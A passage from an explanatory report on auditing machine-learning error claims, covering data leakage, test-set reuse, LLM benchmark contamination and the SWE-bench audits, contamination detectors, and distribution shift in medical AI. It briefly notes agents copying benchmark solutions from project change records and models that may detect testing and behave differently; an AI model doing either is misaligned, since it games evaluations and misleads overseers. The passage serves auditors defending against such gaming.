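All these limits assume that the test questions are a random sample from the target population, and hardly any benchmark is built that way. People write the questions, take them from exams, or keep those that earlier models got wrong. If researchers collect 1,000 questions and keep the 200 that an older model got wrong, a new model's error rate on those 200 may be far higher than its users would experience. A benchmark of exam questions could understate the error rate, because exam questions are usually clearer and more complete than what people type into a chatbot.

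*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy over a larger population of similar questions. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is uncertain only because the model's answers vary randomly, and repeating the questions enough times can make that uncertainty very small. Accuracy over the larger population is also uncertain because the benchmark could have contained other questions, so its error bars are wider. These wider error bars are justified only if the questions resemble a random draw from a population that the tester can describe. "Graduate-level chemistry questions" is not an adequate description, because no list of such questions exists and nobody knows how often each kind occurs.

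A benchmark can still show that one model does better than another on the same tasks, or that a model can do something at all. To support a claim about error in use, the hospital can draw its random sample from all the dosage questions that staff asked last year. If it draws 1,000 questions that count as independent and pharmacists find no more than 12 wrong answers, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the assistant would have answered at least 98% of last year's questions correctly. Applying the figure to next year's questions also assumes that staff will ask about similar patients and drugs.

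## When the test data are not independent of the model

The exact binomial limit is valid only if the test cases had no influence on the network. The hospital's figure for its dosage assistant would be unreliable if some of the 1,000 questions were in the assistant's training data, or if the developer had tried thirty versions on those questions and kept the best. In either case the measured error would probably be too low, and an auditor could not tell this from the counts of questions and mistakes.

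### Leakage in collection and processing

Suppose a share $d$ of the test photographs have copies in the training set, and the network has memorised the right answers for them. It then makes mistakes only on the rest, so its measured error is about $(1-d)\,R(f)$. If 40% of the test photographs have such copies, a scratch detector with a true error of 3% gets a test error of 1.8% and appears to meet the 2% limit.

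Different images of the same patient can also act as copies. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the first version of a 2017 study in which researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The data contained 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and the researchers put a random 80% of the images in the training set and the rest in the validation set. If a patient has four images and one of them is in the validation set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The network memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict the answers. When the researchers later took the patients into account in splitting the data, the network performed worse. The white paper gives no figure for the drop, so the case doesn't show how much the leak affected the results.

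Whether a split of this kind is a mistake depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count related training and test cases as leakage unless the claim is about a population whose cases are related in the same way. If a hospital wants to read follow-up scans of patients already in the training data, a test on those patients may be fair, but a claim about new patients needs a test on patients the training data doesn't include.

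Processing the data before splitting them can also cause leakage. Suppose only one part in a hundred is scratched, and an engineer puts ten copies of every scratched photograph into the collection so that the network sees more of them. If the engineer then splits the collection 80/20 at random, practically every scratched photograph in the test set also occurs in the training set, and the network could find all the scratches in the test from memory.

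| Leak | Example | What an auditor can look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | The same photograph in both sets | Identical or nearly identical files | Remove copies before the split |
| Related cases | One patient or one video in both sets | More images than patients, shared identifiers | Put each patient or video wholly in one set |
| Processing before the split | Choosing inputs or filling in missing values with the test cases included | The order of steps in the code | Split first and calculate everything from the training set |
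| Future data | A stock-price model that learns from later prices | Training dates later than test dates | Train on earlier data and test on later data |
| An input that gives away the answer | Blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure | Very high accuracy from one input alone | Drop inputs that users will not have in time |
| A source tied to the answer | Recordings of each bird species in a different audio format | Differences in source or format between classes | Convert all files to one format |

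In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues have found datasets full of duplicates, developers who processed the data before splitting them into training and test sets, and images from one video in both sets. They do not report how often they found these problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage had affected 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found leakage or related errors in 156 of 171 papers, and one in radiology found them in 39 of 50. These shares can't be generalised to all of machine learning, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The total is probably too low even for the fields it covers, because most reviewers didn't check the papers' code.

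Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code for one topic, the prediction of civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three of them used data in which missing values had been filled in for the training and test cases together, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

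According to Princeton University, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A written description of the split is therefore weak evidence, and so is a completed checklist. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions on which researchers explain why their result is free of leakage, but only someone who can rerun the analysis can verify the answers. An auditor with the data and the training program can split the data again by patient, retrain the model and compare the new test error with the original. If the auditor has only black-box access, they have to collect new cases instead.

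### One test set and many networks

A test set can be free of leakage when a developer first uses it and become unreliable through repeated use. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039 for one network. If the developer fixes $k$ networks in advance, tests them all and reports the best, the union bound gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 networks this is 0.078, only twice the margin for one. About 4,100 test cases would bring it back to 0.039.

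The formula no longer applies if the developer looks at each score before designing the next network. Suppose that 1,001 networks give random verdicts on 1,000 test photographs, so that each has a true accuracy of 50%. The best of them will be right on about 55% of the test photographs. But a developer who knows all the scores can reverse the verdicts of every network that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 51.3%. The developer can then take a majority vote of all 1,001 networks. This vote is right on about 79% of the test photographs, although its accuracy on new photographs is still 50%.

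The developer in this example never saw a test label, but each score gave a little information about the labels, and the vote combined it. With $k$ scores, the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy is at first about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$. It therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, much faster than the margin for networks fixed in advance. A hundred scores are enough to reach a test accuracy of 60%.

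#### Limiting what the developer learns

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that description length can give guarantees here too. If the auditor's answers contain $b$ bits in total, and the developer learns about the test cases in no other way, those answers can lead to at most $2^b$ different networks. The union bound then covers whichever one the developer ends up with:

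$$R(f)\le\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the description-length bound, but it counts the bits of feedback instead of the bits of the network. Ten exact scores on 1,000 cases contain about 100 bits, and the margin for the next network is 0.19. If the auditor answers only "pass" or "fail", ten answers contain 10 bits and the margin is 0.07. An auditor who must use a test set more than once should therefore reveal as little as possible about each result.

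Dwork and colleagues' main proposal is a reusable holdout, in which a program controls the developer's access to the test set. The program compares a network's result on the training data with its result on the test set, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the test result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The developer can ask very many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but must stop when the budget runs out.

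This is awkward for a deep network that makes no training errors. If its true error is 3% and the threshold is one percentage point, nearly every question will use up some of the budget. The program could instead compare the test result with the result on a separate validation set, which would normally be much closer.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for public leaderboards. A team's displayed score changes only when a new entry beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step. With a step of three percentage points, a team can see at most 33 improvements, however many entries it submits. In the voting example, most of the random networks would leave the score unchanged, so the developer could not tell which verdicts to reverse. Blum and Hardt report that the rule withstood practical attacks and worked well on real entries from a competition on Kaggle,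 a website for machine-learning contests.

The Ladder is weaker against a team with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor who uses the Ladder should count entries from a developer's subsidiaries and contractors as the developer's own.

### What reuse did on ImageNet and Kaggle

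Ordinary developers seem to do far less damage than the voting scheme. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2.

Overfitting to the old test photographs through years of reuse is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy on the new ones, although it could have contributed a little. If researchers had been adapting their networks to the old photographs, part of each apparent improvement would have disappeared on the new ones. Instead, each percentage point of improvement on the old photographs went with more than one point on the new, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think that the new photographs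 were slightly harder.

Kaggle competitions allow a more direct comparison, because entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while the organisers keep a second test set for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about a hundred of these competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public scores were a remarkably good guide to the final ranking, even with thousands of teams in one contest.

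The results are more mixed for validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of runs, a setting chosen for its better validation score did worse on separate test data than an earlier choice. The paper also notes that reuse does less harm when there are many classes. The scratch detector has only two, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

None of this makes it safe to reuse test data in an audit. ImageNet researchers evaluated their networks on 50,000 photographs, but an auditor may have only a few hundred cases. Much of the evidence also concerns which network is better, while a claim that the error rate meets a threshold depends on the rate itself. If version 4.1 has a true error of 2.5% and a measured error of 1.8% after repeated testing, it may still be the best network available, but the claim that it meets a 2% threshold is false.

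### Benchmarks in the training data

Developers train language models on large parts of the web, where many benchmark questions and their answers are available. Test data can therefore leak into the training data unintentionally, which is called contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects several estimates of its extent. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. For Meta's Llama 2, the figure was over 16% for MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects.

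These figures measure overlap, not how much the overlap raised the scores. A model's training data may include the encyclopedia article a question is based on but not the question or its answer. Even restricted benchmarks may leak, for example when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another that was already exposed to the questions.

One way to measure the effect is to build a new test that matches the old one. In 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble GSM8K, a public collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. As with ImageNet, the method works only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones.

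#### The audits of SWE-bench

Two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 show how hard it can be to separate contamination from faulty questions. The first covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a software problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it did not ask for. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The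 engineers did not review the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

In a separate test for contamination, OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the original programmer's solution, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns. Another model assessed how much their answers revealed and whether GPT-5's prompts had given too much away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. In one case, the Google model did so when given only the task's identifying number.

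Faulty tests lower a capable model's score and contamination raises it, but faulty tests can also increase the benefit of contamination. If a test requires a name that the task description omits, a model that remembers the original solution has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model referred to a parameter that it knew from the software's release notes but that the task never mentioned. The audit is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks during training, but it does not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

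OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because of faulty tasks. A program had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 to be broken (27%), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken (34%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written. This estimate may be lower because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

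The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, or about 587. Even if they passed every sound task, they must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. In others, a model may have guessed what the test required or remembered it from training. The July audit was about faulty tasks, so it does not show which explanation is right.

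The test environment also leaked solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Models could do this without having seen the solutions in training. An auditor should therefore check which files and websites an agent can reach during a test, and read a sample of its runs.

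### How well contamination detectors work

When a developer keeps its training data secret, an auditor may try to detect contamination from the model's behaviour. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, assuming that these will be higher for text it was trained on. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations which found that these signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can change the result.

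Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that combine signals from many texts:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has certainly not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the comparison texts.
- CoDeC puts a text from the same collection in front of each suspect text. This usually helps a model predict the suspect text, so a fall in its confidence is a sign that it already knows the collection.

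They applied the methods to 25 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60%.

The easiest part of the study used the Pythia models, whose training data are public. It had 32 cases, and in half of them the model had been trained on the texts. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 cases, and all four of its mistakes were failures to detect training. CoDeC reported contamination in every case, so it was right in 16. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12, apparently because 2,000 texts were too few to train a model that could write realistic comparison texts.

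Even the best method needs comparison texts that are absent from the model's training data and come from the same population as the suspect texts, which is hard to achieve. When Zarzecki and colleagues compared the training and test parts of a benchmark, small differences between them could look like contamination. An auditor who has suitable comparison questions can also add answers and use them as a clean test set to measure the model's error directly, which is more useful than testing for contamination.

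False alarms would occur even if the comparison texts were perfect. The study counted a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so a clean model has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm on each benchmark. Over 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 88%. A negative result does not prove that the model is clean, particularly if the training data contained paraphrases of the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that detectors can find only past contamination and cannot certify that a benchmark will stay clean. It recommends recording what the auditor looked for, what access the method required, how often it raised false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

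If a detector flags contamination, that is a good reason to ask the developer for its training records. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open information about where the data came from is still the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean.

### What an auditor can demand

The strongest protection is a sealed test set that the auditor collects after the developer has deposited the weights and that nobody on the developer's side has seen. For machine A, it can consist of parts made after the deposit. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

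Keeping a test set sealed is harder when a language model runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer receives every question the auditor sends. The auditor can ask to run the model on a machine that the developer cannot read, or require by contract that the developer delete the questions. Otherwise, it is safest to treat each question as used once the model has answered it. Questions written after the model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, but they may closely resemble older ones. Sealing also doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested and behaving differently.

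If the auditor has to rely on the developer's own test set, all the data from one person, part or video should be on the same side of the split. If the claim is about future cases, the test data should be later than the training data. If it is about new sites, the test data should come from sites that are not in the training set. The developer should give the auditor the identifiers and dates needed to check this.

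The auditor should also ask for a log of every evaluation on the test set, recording the date, the network version, the score and who saw it. The Bonferroni correction is enough if the log shows that the developer fixed all the networks in advance and tested each once. If each score influenced the next network, that correction is too small. The auditor can then use the larger correction based on bits of feedback if the log is complete, but a new test set is simpler. Without a log, the auditor cannot know what confidence level applies to the result.

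A developer who retrains a network after a failed test needs a new test set, even if they saw only the score. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after use. The auditor of the scratch detector could draw 5,000 parts at the start, seal them in five sets of 1,000, and open one set for each attempt. After a failure, the developer may study the opened set and train on it. Each of the five tests should use 99% confidence to keep the overall risk of passing an inadequate network at 5%. To pass, version 4.1 could then make at most 9 mistakes in 1,000 parts, instead of the 12 allowed in a single test at 95%.

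## Tests at new sites and under changed conditions

Neither a sealed test on parts from machine A nor a bound computed from Austrian training data limits the network's error at a factory in Spain. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the theory behind such guarantees mainly covers new data from the same population and is less established for other populations. Distribution shift is any difference between the sampled population and the one the network is used on.

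### How a 5% error becomes 19%

Suppose that an inspection network misclassifies 54% of green parts and 4% of all others. If 2% of parts in Austria are green, its true error rate there is 0.02 × 54% + 0.98 × 4% = 5%. In a Spanish factory where 30% of parts are green, it is 0.30 × 54% + 0.70 × 4% = 19%. The error rates differ only because the share of green parts differs. Testing more parts in Austria would still give about 5%.

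A general inequality does connect the two errors. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give it for accuracy, and for error rates it reads

$$|R_D(f)-R_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$$

where $D$ is the old population, $D'$ the new one and $d$ a distance between them. One such distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one event. In the example it is 0.28, because the share of green parts rises by 28 percentage points, so the Spanish error can be at most 33%. But this calculation assumes that nothing except the share of green parts has changed. A different lamp alters every photograph a little, and if that is enough to tell the two factories apart, the distance is close to 1 and the inequality allows any error at all.

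### Three ways in which a population can change

| What changes | What stays the same | Example for the scratch detector | Whether unlabelled photographs can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | The right answer for each photograph | More green parts | Often |
| The class frequencies | What scratched and intact parts look like | A worn machine scratches 10% of parts instead of 1% | Sometimes, through a change in the number of alarms |
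| The relation between input and answer | The photographs | A customer counts hairline marks that earlier customers accepted | No |

A change in class frequencies can improve a network's performance on one measure and worsen it on another. For example, a network might miss 10% of scratched parts and raise a false alarm on 1% of intact ones. If the share of scratched parts rises from 1% to 10%, its error rate worsens from 1.1% to 1.9%, but the share of its alarms that are correct improves from 48% to 91%.

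Real sites often differ in all three ways at once. External validation measures the combined effect of these differences by testing a finished network on data from a site that took no part in its development.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They never split an NIH or Mount Sinai patient's images between the training and test data, which avoided the patient leakage that affected an earlier study of the same NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

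A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its high internal score came partly from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 within one of the two systems and 0.733 within the other.

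The researchers tested this explanation by drawing sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately the diagnosis could be predicted from the hospital alone, the better the network did on internal tests and the worse it did in Indiana. This is strong evidence about the cause, because the researchers controlled that relationship and changed nothing else. A larger internal test would only have produced a more precise estimate of the misleading score.

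A second network could tell which hospital system an image came from in 99.95% of NIH cases and 99.98% of Mount Sinai cases. The total variation distance between the two sets of images is therefore at least about 0.999, so the general inequality gives no useful bound. Some images showed a metal marker in a style specific to the site, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital system without it. The problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia.

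With a threshold set to find at least 95% of the pneumonia cases, 28% of the joint network's alarms were correct in the internal test and 1.3% in Indiana. Much of this drop occurred because only 1% of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Even at the internal false-alarm rate, only about 3.2% of the Indiana alarms would have been correct. The rest of the drop came from an increase in false alarms, from 29% to 77% of the images without pneumonia.

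The Indiana sample had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The researchers found no significant drop at the new site in two of the study's five comparisons, but with so few cases they could have missed a real one. The sites also labelled their images by different methods, which may explain part of the differences in performance.

### COVID-19 detectors that learned the source of the image

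Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained similar networks on the same kind of data. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in publications and other online sources, while all 112,120 negative images came from NIH. A network could therefore use any difference between the sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

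DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as the training data and 0.76 on images from Spain. They then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because both classes came from one region. The internal AUC was 0.995, but the AUC on the first collection was 0.70. Simpler models showed the same kind of drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different label definitions do not seem to explain it.

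The researchers traced some of these shortcuts by editing images. Swapping the letters that mark left and right between a positive and a negative image moved the network's output towards the other class significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

An external test could miss some of these shortcuts. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex at both sites. If most COVID-19 patients at both hospitals were men, a network that relied on sex would keep part of its score at the new site without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation alone may be insufficient and developers should also examine which features a network uses. The external score is still correct for a claim limited to hospitals where the same association holds,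 but it becomes misleading when the association changes.

Auditors can also search the data for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each use one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, to separate positive from negative X-rays. They succeeded on COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. Failure to separate the X-rays rules out only the shortcuts that the programs test.

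### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

The best-known external validation of a medical prediction model concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network, and Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

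*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

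The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the research team who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered imprecise. Two definitions can give the same patient record different labels, so an auditor who accepted Epic's figure would also have been accepting Epic's definition. Michigan's results were also not typical of every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from 2026, cites external validations of this first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

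In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, built from decision trees, that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had adjusted and installed it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
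|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that finds 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version did better than the first at all four sites, and its AUC at Emory and MetroHealth was above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, so performance at a new site can also be better than expected. But a threshold from one system would not work at another. Finding 60% of the cases in Michigan requires a threshold of 14, and the model would find fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

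The researchers suggest that sepsis acquired before admission is easier to predict, so the mix of cases may be one reason for the differences. Four systems are too few to separate this from other explanations. The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. Every system had adjusted the model, so the study tested four related models and cannot show how the unadjusted one would perform.

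### Networks with equal test scores

A shortcut in the data can affect every network trained on that data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. Any network has to use the ink to do as well as possible on such data.

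The paper is mainly about a different problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out cases but differ in other ways. For instance, two versions of the scratch detector may both reach a 2% error in Austria, one by detecting the shape of a scratch and the other by detecting its glint under the Austrian lamps. The Austrian test cannot distinguish them, and which one the developer gets may depend on the random starting weights.

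D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks for ordinary photographs, medical images, text and hospital records, varying only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. In every application, the networks scored about the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests. The shift in conditions could explain a uniform drop in performance but not this variation, which shows that the original data had not determined how the network would behave under new conditions.

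The researchers used three designs for these stress tests, which an auditor could apply to the scratch detector:

- A stratified test compares the error on different groups, such as green and blue parts.
- A shifted test measures the average error on a changed population, such as parts under new lamps.
- A contrastive test changes one thing about a case and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

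A contrastive test can work without labels. If the auditor photographs each part under two lamps and the network gives different verdicts for 6% of the parts, one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong. The error rate across all the photographs is therefore at least 3%. A low rate of disagreement is weaker evidence, because the network could give the same wrong verdict under both lamps.

### Predicting accuracy on the new population

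Some researchers have hoped that performance on the old population could at least predict performance on the new one. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on both. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, after a standard rescaling, the points lay close to a straight line for many pairs of populations. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 if all points lie exactly on the line.

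| Change in population | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife data come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Accuracy was usually lower on the new population, which put the line below the diagonal, but models that did better on the old population generally also did better on the new one. This held across different architectures, training times and amounts of data.

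Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, is an exception. The task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and the new images come from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stains and scans its samples differently. Among models that were right on 95% of images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs. The line also did not hold for some artificial changes, such as random noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs.

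In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues later reported cases where the relation is reversed. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can make the models with better test scores do worse on the new population, and that more data does not necessarily help.

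Even a line that fits very well is of little use for certification, because fitting it requires labelled cases from the new population and the results of many other models on them. An auditor who has those cases can test the developer's network on them directly. The line is more useful to a developer choosing between candidate networks for a kind of shift where others have already established it.

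### Language models on altered questions

Testers can create a changed population for language models by rewriting questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). All the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed, and adding a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer reduced performance by up to 65%.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. In one version, the original solution method still works. In the other, a small change in wording makes a different method necessary. On this second version, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some wrong answers came from still applying the original method. Part of the drop may reflect harder problems, so the version that keeps the original method is a useful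 comparison.

Developers have released much stronger models since, so an auditor should repeat such tests on the model being audited rather than rely on the published drops. For the hospital's dosage assistant, pharmacists could take 300 real questions and write two variants of each. One would add an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's occupation, that should not affect the dose. The other would change the patient's kidney function enough to change the right dose. An assistant that fails on either variant has a fault that a random sample of last year's questions might not reveal. Because the pharmacists chose the changes, the failure rate on the variants cannot be taken as the assistant's error rate in use.

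### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

An auditor can sometimes calculate a limit for the new population without labelled cases from it. Every such method replaces the missing labels with an assumption that the auditor must have reasons to accept.

#### Reweighting the old test

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the auditor can give more weight to old test cases that are more common in the new population:

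$$R_{D'}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}$$

The weight is 30/2 = 15 for green parts and 70/98, or about 0.71, for all others. Applying these weights to the Austrian error of 54% on green parts and 4% on the rest gives the correct 19%.

The price is a loss of precision. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

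which is 200 for an Austrian test of 1,000 parts with 20 green ones. The real loss is even greater here because the errors are concentrated among those 20 parts. The estimate is about as precise as one from 135 random Spanish parts.

The auditor has to assume that each kind of input has the same right answer at both sites, that every kind of Spanish input also occurs in Austria, and that the weights are correct. For paint colours, the weights can come from the factory's records. For whole photographs, nobody knows the weights $w(x)$, and if a program can tell the sites apart almost perfectly, hardly any old photographs resemble the new ones. Reweighting by colour then works only if the network's error on each colour is the same at both sites.

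When class frequencies change, the auditor can weight the miss rate and the false-alarm rate by the new shares of scratched and intact parts. This assumes that scratched parts in Spain look like scratched parts in Austria.

#### Limits for the worst group

If the new shares are unknown, the auditor can calculate a separate limit for each group and use the highest one. The overall error is an average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest, whatever the mix. For the inspection network, the largest group error is 54%. If the test had included only 20 green parts and the network had misclassified 11 of them, the exact limit would be about 77% at 97.5% confidence. The auditor therefore needs a large sample from every group to get a useful limit.

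This method requires no data from the new site, but the auditor must assume that every new case belongs to one of the tested groups and that the error within each group stays the same. A new paint colour violates the first condition, and new lamps may violate the second.

#### Tests that accept or reject a population

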